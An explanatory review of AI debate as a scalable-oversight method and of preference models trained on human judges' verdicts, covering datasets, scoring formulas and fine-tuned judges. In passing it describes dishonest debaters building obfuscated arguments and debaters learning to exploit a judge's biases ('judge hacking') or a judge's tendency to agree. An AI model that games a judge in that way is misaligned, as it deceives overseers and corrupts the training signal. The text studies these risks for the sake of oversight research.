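# Preference models that predict which arguments human judges find persuasive

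## Debate, judges and preference models

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads their arguments and picks an answer. The judge can be a person or another language model, usually one weaker than the debaters. The judge's choice, or verdict, can serve as a training signal, with the winning debater earning a reward. If honest arguments tend to win, this training should make models more honest.

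Training needs many verdicts, and human judges are slow and expensive. A preference model substitutes for them by giving each output a score that predicts how much a judge will favour it. Suppose a newspaper editor picks between two headlines every day for a year. A program fitted to her picks can score tomorrow's headlines before she sees them, and a writer can use the scores to decide which draft to send her. A headline's accuracy affects its score only to the extent that accuracy affected her picks.

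A few researchers train models to score arguments using human verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, instead prompted OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4-Turbo to choose between the two answers. They scored each argument by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the argument defended. Researchers can also train a judge model (a language model that gives verdicts in place of a human) on the correct answers, but its score then estimates what is true rather than what humans think. Developers call any of these scorers a reward model when they use its scores as the reward in training.

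### Why have AI systems argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. They start from how much a human supervisor can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Others she can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers this second case. People rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the AI system trains to raise the reward. But an answer can also contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be wrong, so something has to check them, then check those checks, and so on. Debate lets this chain of criticism continue.

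In 2018 this was mostly a worry about the future. AI agents now write software on their own, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of such an agent directly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warned that ordinary RLHF trains models to sound truthful if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones. Researchers call this whole problem scalable oversight.

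### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

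The judge follows a plain-language instruction, for example that the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing. After training, the agent can stop at step 2 and answer without a debate.

The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a liar facing an equally capable opponent should expect to lose, and training might settle into an equilibrium where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The 2018 paper calls the claim empirical. It may hold for only some questions and judges.

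"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead until Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places' beaches, temperatures and flights. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but because each side picks its best reply at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end and see who won.

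The judge in this story is wrong, or right for bad reasons, at several points during the debate. This matters for preference models because a model that scores an argument before the opponent has replied is also judging an unfinished debate.

There is a mathematical version. Replace the human with a fast algorithm $H$ that can only check simple statements, where "fast" means that its running time grows polynomially with the length of the question $q$. Alone, it can answer whatever $H(q)$ computes. If an AI system supplies a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can confirm any claim of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that some evidence exists which passes the check. Now add an opponent who may reply with any $y$:

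$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

The claim now holds only if some opening $x$ survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another quantifier, and with polynomially many rounds the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. One such problem is counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

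Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, which assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the last small step. In practice, people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and debaters may not find the best moves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate (2026)* objects that the theoretical literature has largely not addressed how to make sure a model learns the correct answers.

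The central claim also faces a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020, from human debates about counterintuitive physics questions. According to Michael and colleagues, a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many pieces. Both sides knew the argument was wrong, but neither could confidently locate the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Where such arguments are easy to make, refuting a lie is harder than telling one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate aims to reduce the problem.

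One objection to debate, which the 2018 paper itself raises, is that rewarding AI systems for being convincing sounds a lot like training them to deceive. The standard answer is that the opponent will expose the deception. Julian Michael gives this answer in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and adds that judges can enforce norms of good faith. The answer is reasonable as long as there is an opponent and the judge listens to the opponent.

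### A learned predictor of verdicts

The 2018 paper proposes a verdict predictor in only a few sentences, under the heading "Human time is expensive". There may not be enough human time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's reward, using the same technique that underlies RLHF. The predictor then judges most debates and people judge the rest. Relying on human judges could also put debate at a competitive disadvantage, since a rival method that trains purely in simulation, without people, could generate experience far faster. Elasky and colleagues note in 2026 that human labels remain expensive and that developers typically collect them in advance, so the labels fit the model less well as training changes it.

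On the 2018 argument, the predictor can be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. It should therefore also need less training data. This is an assumption, and recent evidence gives some reason to doubt it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the result stated in the title, with some exceptions among the models. Their model judges were trying to pick the true answer rather than predict what a person would pick, so the result doesn't refute the assumption. But a model that gains little from reading a debate may also be poor at predicting how people respond to one.

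The paper also proposes showing the same debate to the predictor and to a human, and measuring how closely their judgments match. This check is direct and takes little effort, but it measures only agreement with the human. A predictor that matches people perfectly will make the same mistakes they do, and will reward a debater who fools them. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for debaters learning to exploit a judge's biases. A learned judge also adds its own errors to the human ones. The check's results can become outdated because the debaters keep changing afterward, and for this reason Michael and colleagues recommend collecting new human judgments throughout training.

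Michael and colleagues also discuss what the predictor should be trained to output, which the 2018 paper leaves open. It could predict the correct answer, the probabilities that human judges assigned to each side, or some mixture. If a judge model is trained to predict the correct answer and knows as much as the debaters, it may answer from memory and ignore the arguments, and the debaters would then learn nothing about arguing well from its verdicts. Training on human judgments might help, but they are not sure that it fully solves the problem.

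### The hidden-story task

Testing debate requires questions whose answers the experimenter can check but the judge can't answer. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at suitable tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information the judge lacked as a substitute for better reasoning. In their own small experiment, only the debaters could see images of handwritten digits, and they revealed pixels to the judge one at a time.

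Michael and colleagues moved this set-up to text, and most later experiments use their design. The questions come from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and people who had read the whole passage wrote the questions. Only half of the questions are answerable under tight time pressure, so skimming is often not enough. One question, reprinted in *L-Eval* (2023), asks why a character named Syme accepted a mission with someone named Tate. The correct answer is that he felt he would collect a reward along the way. The other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, or that he had no plan for his life.

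For each debate, the experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters read the story, but the judge never does. The stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge is almost useless. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges began within five percentage points of 50/50 in 91% of debates. Khan and colleagues filtered the questions further, keeping only those that every unhurried reader answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds did.

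Because the judge can't see the story, a debater could make up any plot, so Khan and colleagues use verified quotations as a safeguard. A debater puts quotation tags around a passage, and a program strips out punctuation and capital letters and searches the story for an exact match. The judge sees each tagged quotation marked as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. This meets a condition from the 2018 paper, that whatever the debaters reveal must not itself be a lie. For example, two people cannot usefully debate the result of a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin. A match proves only that the words occur in the story. The character speaking them may be lying, or the next line may contradict them, and the opponent has to point this out.

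Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence of this sort. Elasky and colleagues add that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from fetching evidence rather than better checking. Supervising an AI system that reasons better than its supervisor is harder than supervising one that has only read a story the supervisor hasn't.

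Michael and colleagues also changed the original 2018 game, in which the agents chose their own answers and nobody had to lie. They assigned the answers, so one debater always defended a false one. They let the judge ask questions between turns, and they dropped the rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, because even honest debaters misread things.

### Consultancy

To test whether the opponent in a debate helps, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores exactly 50%. The researchers doubled the expert's length limits so that the judge would get as much text per round as in a debate. They deliberately designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an unopposed expert is trying to mislead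 the judge half the time.

Consultancy in which the model is assigned an answer to defend remains the usual baseline for debate, and Carro and colleagues still used it in October 2026. Elasky and colleagues object that this baseline can make debate look better than it is, because a consultant may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen. They prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it produced itself.

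### Win rate, Elo rating and judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues supply the measures that most of this research relies on. The win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. For debater $D_1$ over $N$ questions, where $J_i$ is the judge's pick on question $i$ and $a_{i1}$ is the answer that $D_1$ defends:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{J_i = a_{i1}\}$$

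The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the judge picks a debater's answer and 0 otherwise. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two debaters swap sides and the experimenters average the results. The debater with an average above one half is more persuasive.

Win rates only compare two debaters at a time. To rank many of them, the researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, which gives each debater a single number $E$ such that the difference between two numbers predicts the win rate:

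$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A debater with the same rating as its opponent has a predicted win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises this to about 64%, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. The ratings are chosen to minimize the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates across all pairings. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so one debater's rating is set to zero.

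Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in self-play, where both debaters are copies of the same model. For consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy when the consultant is assigned the correct answer and when it is assigned the incorrect one.

Of these three measures, only judge accuracy requires the correct answers. Researchers can compute win rates and Elo ratings with just a judge and a set of questions, even questions nobody can answer. This makes both measures attractive as training targets, but it also means they can't show by themselves that debate is working. In self-play with swapped sides, the average win rate is one half by construction, regardless of the judge's accuracy.

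## Collecting debate judgments to learn from

A preference model learns from past judgments, so its builder first has to decide what each judgment should record. The obvious choice is who won the debate. Researchers have also recorded how confident the judge was, how much a listener's belief changed, and which of two arguments for the same side people found stronger. A builder can also use the correct answers as labels instead of people's reactions.

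### What the model should predict

Recording only the winner takes the least effort, and the debate game rewards winning, but this label leaves out the margin. A debater gets one win whether the judge leans 51% towards their answer or is certain of it.

Michael and colleagues kept the margin by asking their judges for a probability at every turn. They ranked the judges by their average score on this formula:

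$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times she chose to continue the debate. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. Before any penalty for extra rounds, being right at 95% scores about −0.07 and being wrong at 95% scores about −4.3, so overstating her confidence can lower her score sharply. Over many debates, a judge gets her best average by reporting what she believes. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, so debaters were already competing to raise the judge's confidence as well as to win.

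In debates between people, the judges were still overconfident when they claimed to be at least 95% sure, as they were right 88% of the time. When they claimed to be less than 90% sure, they tended to be underconfident. A model that predicts the judges' stated probabilities well will reproduce both errors.

A final probability also depends on where the judge started. This hardly matters for the hidden stories, where nearly everyone starts near 50%, but it matters a lot for politics. A listener who ends at 70% agreement may have started at 30% or at 90%. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) used public debates that account for this by having the audience vote before and after. The side that gains the most votes wins, even if most of the room still disagrees with it.

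Belief change can also be measured one person at a time. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, argue against people's opinions, usually for four turns. Each person rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100. If the first rating $b_{pre}$ was 50 or lower, the model argued for the proposition ($s=1$), and otherwise it argued against ($s=-1$). The measure of persuasion is the movement in the model's direction:

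$$\Delta = (b_{post} - b_{pre})\cdot s$$

Since the model always argues against the listener's starting side, careless ratings will tend to shift toward the model's side. A control group that talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, gives a baseline for this shift.

Most persuasion studies, including the large ones by Hackenburg and colleagues, record only the first and last ratings. Moore and colleagues also collected one after every message from the model. Of the 84 listeners whose ratings they sorted into groups, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. With only two ratings per person, a researcher could not tell which message moved a listener, or that some of its effect had already worn off.

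The remaining option is to compare arguments for the same side. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected judgments on pairs of web arguments that take the same position. A debater makes the same comparison when it chooses between two drafts for its assigned answer. Comparing two arguments is also easier than rating one. *What Changed Your Mind* (2020) reports that people do little better than guessing when they judge whether a single argument is persuasive. The drawback is that the arguments face no opponent, and one that reads well alone may fail once someone replies to it.

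The labels in these datasets may also measure quality rather than persuasion. For IBM, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, asked people which argument most people would prefer. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked annotators whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech. Neither label required anyone to change their mind. *Persuasion Index* (2026) uses such ratings as a stand-in for persuasiveness, citing earlier work that found the two correlated.

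A dataset like *QuALITY* already contains correct answers, so using them requires no judges. But such answers exist only for questions that somebody has settled, while people can judge a debate on any question. The dataset's answers are also imperfect. Michael and colleagues asked debaters afterwards whether the official answer was right, and estimated from their replies that an ideal judge would match it only about 92.5% of the time.

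If a builder can collect only one kind of label, the judge's probabilities at each turn of the debate are probably the best choice, because they also show who won and how much the judge's view changed.

### The available data

| Source | Material | Size | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debates and consultancies about hidden stories | 413 sessions, including 154 debates between people | The judge's probability at each turn |
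| Wang and colleagues | Public debates between experts | 118 debates | The side that gained the most audience votes |
| Moore and colleagues | Conversations with a language model | 255 conversations | The listener's belief, from 0 to 100 |
| Habernal and Gurevych | Pairs of web arguments | About 16,000 pairs | The more convincing argument |
| Toledo and colleagues | Pairs of short arguments | About 14,000 pairs | The argument most people would prefer |
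| Gretz and colleagues | Single short arguments | 30,497 arguments on 71 topics | Whether annotators would recommend it |

Only the dataset in the first row resembles AI debate. Nineteen people took part, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and every judge was human. GPT-4 argued in 163 of the sessions. Michael and colleagues didn't train a preference model, but they released the data so others could train models on it.

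The judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies with a human expert. That leaves about 25 wrong verdicts among the 154 debates. The judge's choice and the correct answer give different training labels only in those debates, which are far too few for a model to learn what fools people.

The GPT-4 sessions are also out of date. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies, partly because it was bad at lying. They did better when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 2026, Moore and colleagues cited studies in which language models persuaded people better than other people did. A scorer trained on the 2023 debates would have few examples of skilled lying by an AI system to learn from.

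Khan and colleagues collected human verdicts on debates between language models, and the *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an experiment in which non-programmers judged arguments about coding questions. These collections are small compared with the sets of argument pairs.

Annotators agree more when comparing two arguments than when judging one, but their agreement is still far from perfect. Toledo and colleagues had the same arguments labelled both singly and in pairs, with 15 to 17 annotators for each item. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.1 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. When a crowd relabelled 500 pairs a few months later, the share of people preferring each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, the correlation between two halves of the annotators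 was only 0.53.

These numbers somewhat overstate how reliable pairwise judgments are, because the researchers chose pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and drew the relabelled sample from pairs on which at least 70% of annotators had agreed. Two drafts from the same debater will often be closer in quality than that. When neither draft is clearly better, forcing a choice produces an arbitrary label, so some researchers allow ties, as in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025).

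The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of arguments. Toledo and colleagues collected 879 arguments that social media does more harm than good, and comparing them all with each other would take 385,881 pairs. For this reason, Gretz and colleagues went back to rating arguments individually, with ten annotators for each.

### What else affects a verdict

One side of a question can be easier to defend, even if supporters and opponents win about equally often across many debates. In the public debates that Wang and colleagues studied, the side supporting the motion won 60 of 118. But topics within a debate can still favour one side. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, discussing the execution of innocent people helps the abolitionists however they phrase it.

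Wang and colleagues built a model around this idea and trained it on the audience results. Their program divides a transcript into topics, about 14 per debate, and treats each topic as strong or weak for each side. It infers these strengths without human labels, using patterns that link features of the speakers' language, such as pronouns, questions and formal words, to winning. It then predicts the winner from both the language and the strengths.

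The model picked the winner in 87 of the 118 debates (73.7%) when tested on each one after training on the other 117. A model with only the linguistic features got 78 right (66.1%), and always picking the supporting side would have got 60. The researchers report that the difference between the two models is statistically significant, but it is only nine debates. Three annotators who rated topics without knowing who had won provide some independent support. They called 44.4% of the winners' topics strong, against 30.1% of the losers'. A preference model trained on these verdicts would therefore learn which topics are good to talk about as well as how to argue well.

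Speaking order can also matter. The first speaker may set the terms of the debate, while the last can answer without being rebutted. Michael and colleagues assigned the two positions at random and had both debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds one debater always went first, but the judge saw neither speech until both were submitted. This also hid how long each debater took, which would have been a clue because the dishonest one often needed more time. Order is easier to handle with written pairs, and in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), annotators saw two arguments side by side in random order.

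Longer arguments can look better because they contain more. Toledo and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 20%. Gretz and colleagues limited every argument to between 35 and 210 characters, and length still correlated with quality at about 0.2. Matching lengths keeps the model from learning that longer is better, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore length. If a debater later writes something three times as long, the model won't have been trained on how to score it.

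A judge's prior opinion can also affect the judgment. Using hidden stories mostly removes this influence, but the story debates then contain almost no evidence of how people respond when they have strong views, which Michael and colleagues list as a limitation. IBM told its annotators to set their own opinions aside when rating single arguments, but people may not be able to do this. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) cites earlier evidence that personality and prior stance both affect how persuasive an argument is.

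Judges also differ in skill. In the story debates, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, while the other judges were right in just under 80% of theirs. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of the wrong verdicts, sometimes several for one debate. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could rebut much. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8%. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a lapse by the debater rather than the judge. The judges also learned as they went, because they saw the correct answer after every debate.

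One way to deal with unreliable judges is to give them less weight. Gretz and colleagues gave each annotator $i$ a reliability $r_i$, based on how well that person agreed with the other annotators. An argument's score is then the share of reliability belonging to the people who said yes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} r_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} r_i}$$

This works well against people who click at random, but the formula doesn't distinguish them from people with consistent, unusual tastes, who also disagree with the crowd. The resulting scores lean towards what the majority likes.

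### Separating the argument from the side and the listener

Swapping sides deals with the advantage of an easy answer. Suppose that one debater is better than the other by an amount $s$, and that answer A is easier to defend than answer B by an amount $b$. The first debater's chances of winning are

$$P(\text{win with A}) = \sigma(s + b), \qquad P(\text{win with B}) = \sigma(s - b)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Converting both win rates back with the inverse of $\sigma$ and averaging them makes $b$ cancel. If the debater wins 80% of the time with A and 40% with B, then $s$ is about 0.49, which would give a 62% win rate on an evenly balanced question. The plain average that Khan and colleagues use gives 60%, which is close.

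The calculation assumes that a debater has the same advantage whichever side they argue. If one debater is unusually bad at defending false answers, the average mixes two different skills. Swapping sides is also impossible with data like the public debates, where experts argue for what they believe and each debate happens only once. Nor does swapping correct for differences between listeners.

Item response models address those differences. They come from educational testing, where a student's result depends both on her ability and on how hard the questions were. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, put listeners in the place of students and arguments in the place of questions. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that argument $j$ persuades listener $i$ is

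$$P(y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\alpha_i - \beta_j)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how persuadable the listener is and $\beta_j$ is how hard the argument is to be persuaded by. Take an argument with $\beta = 0$. It persuades a listener with $\alpha = 1$ about 73% of the time and a listener with $\alpha = -1$ about 27% of the time. If only the first kind of listener ever heard it, its raw success rate would make it look much stronger than it is. The model corrects for this by using how the same listeners responded to other arguments.

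A second version adds a number $\phi_j$ for how much the response depends on the listener's leaning:

$$P(y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\alpha_i \phi_j - \beta_j)$$

The listener's number $\alpha_i$ now works more like a position on a political scale. With $\beta = 0$, an argument with $\phi = 0$ has a 50% chance of persuading any listener. An argument with $\phi = 2$ persuades listeners at $\alpha = 1$ about 88% of the time and listeners at $\alpha = -1$ about 12% of the time. In an audience split evenly between those two positions, both arguments succeed half the time, so a preference model that learns only the average would give them the same score. A debater rewarded by one particular judge would soon learn which argument persuades that judge more often.

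To score arguments that nobody has judged yet, Kornilova and colleagues calculate $\beta_j$ and $\phi_j$ from features of the text and the speaker, each multiplied by a learned weight. They trained one such model on about 60,000 audience responses to 6,320 debates on the website debate.org. It predicted which side a voter would favour 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speakers' declared positions on political issues predicted the votes better (61.1%) than the words of their arguments did (58.1%). The listener scores also separated liberals from conservatives, although the model was not given anyone's affiliation. Much of what a model can learn from these votes is whether the voter and the speaker share politics. The text features were simple word counts, though, so a modern language model might learn more from the arguments.

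This method needs each listener to respond to several arguments and each argument to reach several listeners. Kornilova and colleagues kept only voters who had responded to at least ten debates. The story debates of Michael and colleagues meet only the first condition, because the same small group judged repeatedly but each debate had one judge. Someone training a model on them could estimate which judges are better, but couldn't tell whether a particular result was due to a strong argument or a weak judge. Having several people judge the same transcript would fix this, at several times the cost.

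### What existing datasets leave out

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, argue that existing datasets cover the dialogue, the evidence or the outcome of a debate but rarely all three. The public debates, for example, come with full transcripts and votes but no explanation from the people who changed their vote, and the argument pairs have no dialogue.

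The group, based at Brown University, proposes a set of linked tables. One holds every speech in order, with the speaker, their role and the stage of the debate. Another holds each piece of evidence, with its source, the excerpt quoted and ratings of its credibility and relevance. The last holds the verdict and the judge's written reasons. The researchers also want to record the judge's expertise and the prompts given to AI debaters. They hope to use these records to detect particular biases. Anchoring, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever comes first, should appear as a link between a speech's place in the order and the verdict. The halo effect should appear when a speaker's identity or a source's reputation predicts the verdict better than the content does.

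Under the planned protocol, judges record a win or a loss at the end of the debate, so the dataset would lack the turn-by-turn probabilities that Michael and colleagues recorded. Judges also can't be expected to report their biases in their written reasons, since Liu and colleagues define biases as unconscious.

Experiments can get around that problem. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a follow-up project by the same group, tests for biases by swapping which side benefits from them. The researchers give one side an advantage in presentation, then move it to the other side and check whether the winner changes. If it does, the presentation decided the debate. They were aiming to finish a first version, with a full dataset and a model of human judges, by September 2026.

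## Training the model and testing it against human judges

The usual way to turn collected verdicts into a scorer is to train a model on them with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A builder can also ask an existing language model which side it prefers, without further training, or fine-tune such a model (train it a little further) so that its choices look more like people's. The test for all of these scorers is whether they predict human verdicts left out of their training.

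### From verdicts to scores

Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Call this number $r(a)$ for an argument $a$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two arguments into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Suppose the arguments score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the first argument a 69% chance of winning.

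Training fits the scores to the recorded verdicts. For each verdict, it computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the side that won:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

The loss is 0.37 if the first side won and 1.17 if it lost. A model that gives every argument the same score always predicts 50%, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, on every verdict. A trained model is useful only if its average loss on new verdicts is lower than that.

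Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. In the example, a win for the first side widens the difference with a gradient of 0.31, while a loss narrows it with a gradient of 0.69. Surprising verdicts therefore change the model most. Some are surprising because the model misjudged the debate, and others because the judge made a mistake.

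For a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model trained on a few hundred verdicts can become far too sure of itself. The judge's stated confidence helps here. If the judge gave the first side a probability $c$ and the model gives it $p$, the loss becomes

$$L = -c \ln p - (1 - c)\ln(1 - p)$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.69$, the loss is 0.53. The loss is lowest when $p$ is also 0.8, which takes a score difference of about 1.39. A larger difference increases the loss again.

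The curve is the one Elo ratings use, on a different scale, and a score difference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 139 Elo points. But an Elo rating comes from a debater's record, while the preference model computes its score from the text of an argument, so it can score an argument that nobody has judged.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. A score of 1.2 on one question is hard to compare with a score of 0.4 on another unless the training data link the two. Giving each argument a single score also forces a strict ranking. If $a$ leads $b$ by 0.8 and $b$ leads $c$ by 0.8, the model must predict that $a$ beats $c$ 83% of the time. Debate results don't have to follow such a ranking. For example, a bold claim might beat an argument with no relevant quotation and lose badly to one that includes such a quotation.

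The basic formula has no room for ties either. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a study from Google DeepMind, used an extension with an extra number $\nu$ greater than 1:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + \nu\, e^{r(b)}}$$

Setting $\nu$ to 1 gives back the Bradley-Terry model. With $\nu = 1.5$, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 mean a 60% chance that the first argument wins, a 23% chance that the second does, and a 17% chance of a tie.

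### Reading arguments separately or together

The model computes the score $r(a)$ from one argument alone, so scoring 32 candidate arguments takes 32 readings, whereas comparing every pair would take 496. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared every pair in groups of eight answers, and needed 56 judgments per group because they showed each of the 28 pairs in both orders. Reading each argument separately also means that order can't affect the scores. But the model can't tell whether the other side has already answered the argument, or has quoted the next line of the story, which reverses the argument's meaning.

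*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared a judge's accuracy when it read opposing speeches separately and when it read them together. The questions were about stories the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Two consultants argued for different answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge found the correct answer 72% of the time when it read the two sets of speeches separately and the researchers averaged its probabilities, and 75% of the time when it read both sets together.

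Reading the two consultants' arguments together raised the judge's accuracy by three points, even though neither consultant was replying to the other. This measures how well the judge found the truth, and the gain might be larger or smaller for predicting what a person would choose. A builder with thousands of drafts to score may decide that three points don't justify the extra readings.

### Asking a language model

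A builder who has no human verdicts can describe the task to a language model in a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this generative reward modelling, and many researchers call it LLM-as-a-judge. The textbook reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, that instructs the model to judge two responses impartially. The model must ignore their order and length, explain its comparison, and finish with a letter indicating the better response or a tie.

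A letter gives no margin, so Khan and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind it. A language model assigns a log-probability to every possible next token. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the values for the letters A and B, the probability for A is

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Log-probabilities of −0.2 for A and −1.9 for B, for example, give A a probability of 85%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log-probabilities in place of scores, but nobody has fitted them to human verdicts. The researchers expected the base version of GPT-4, before its training as a chatbot, to give better-calibrated probabilities. They couldn't use it because it always chose A, whichever answer was in that position.

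The meaning of a persuasiveness score depends on how the prompt is worded. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instructs a language model not to check facts and asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how persuasive each message from a fellow consultant feels, along with how likely it is to switch answers and how far its confidence moves. These ratings directly measure how persuasive the model finds a message, but they don't show whether the same message would persuade a person.

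*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses a language model to score an argument on six persuasion strategies. A small network then uses those scores and the listener's initial opinion to predict the listener's opinion after the argument. Only the small network needs to be trained on human ratings. For comparison, the researchers also asked a language model to predict the final opinion directly. In one version, they told it that an argument can lower agreement as well as raise it.

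### Fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues wanted a judge whose probabilities could serve as a reward for training debaters, and they first tried GPT-4-Turbo without fine-tuning. Its probabilities were overconfident. It also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time, so even if it sided with every consultant who was right, it also sided with 44% of those who were wrong. A model trained against this judge could have won by exploiting its tendency to agree.

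The researchers fine-tuned the model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They labeled each transcript with the human judge's verdict and confidence, from 50% to 100%. Roughly one verdict in ten was wrong, and they kept the wrong ones in the training data. The model is one of the few scorers in debate research trained on human verdicts about debates.

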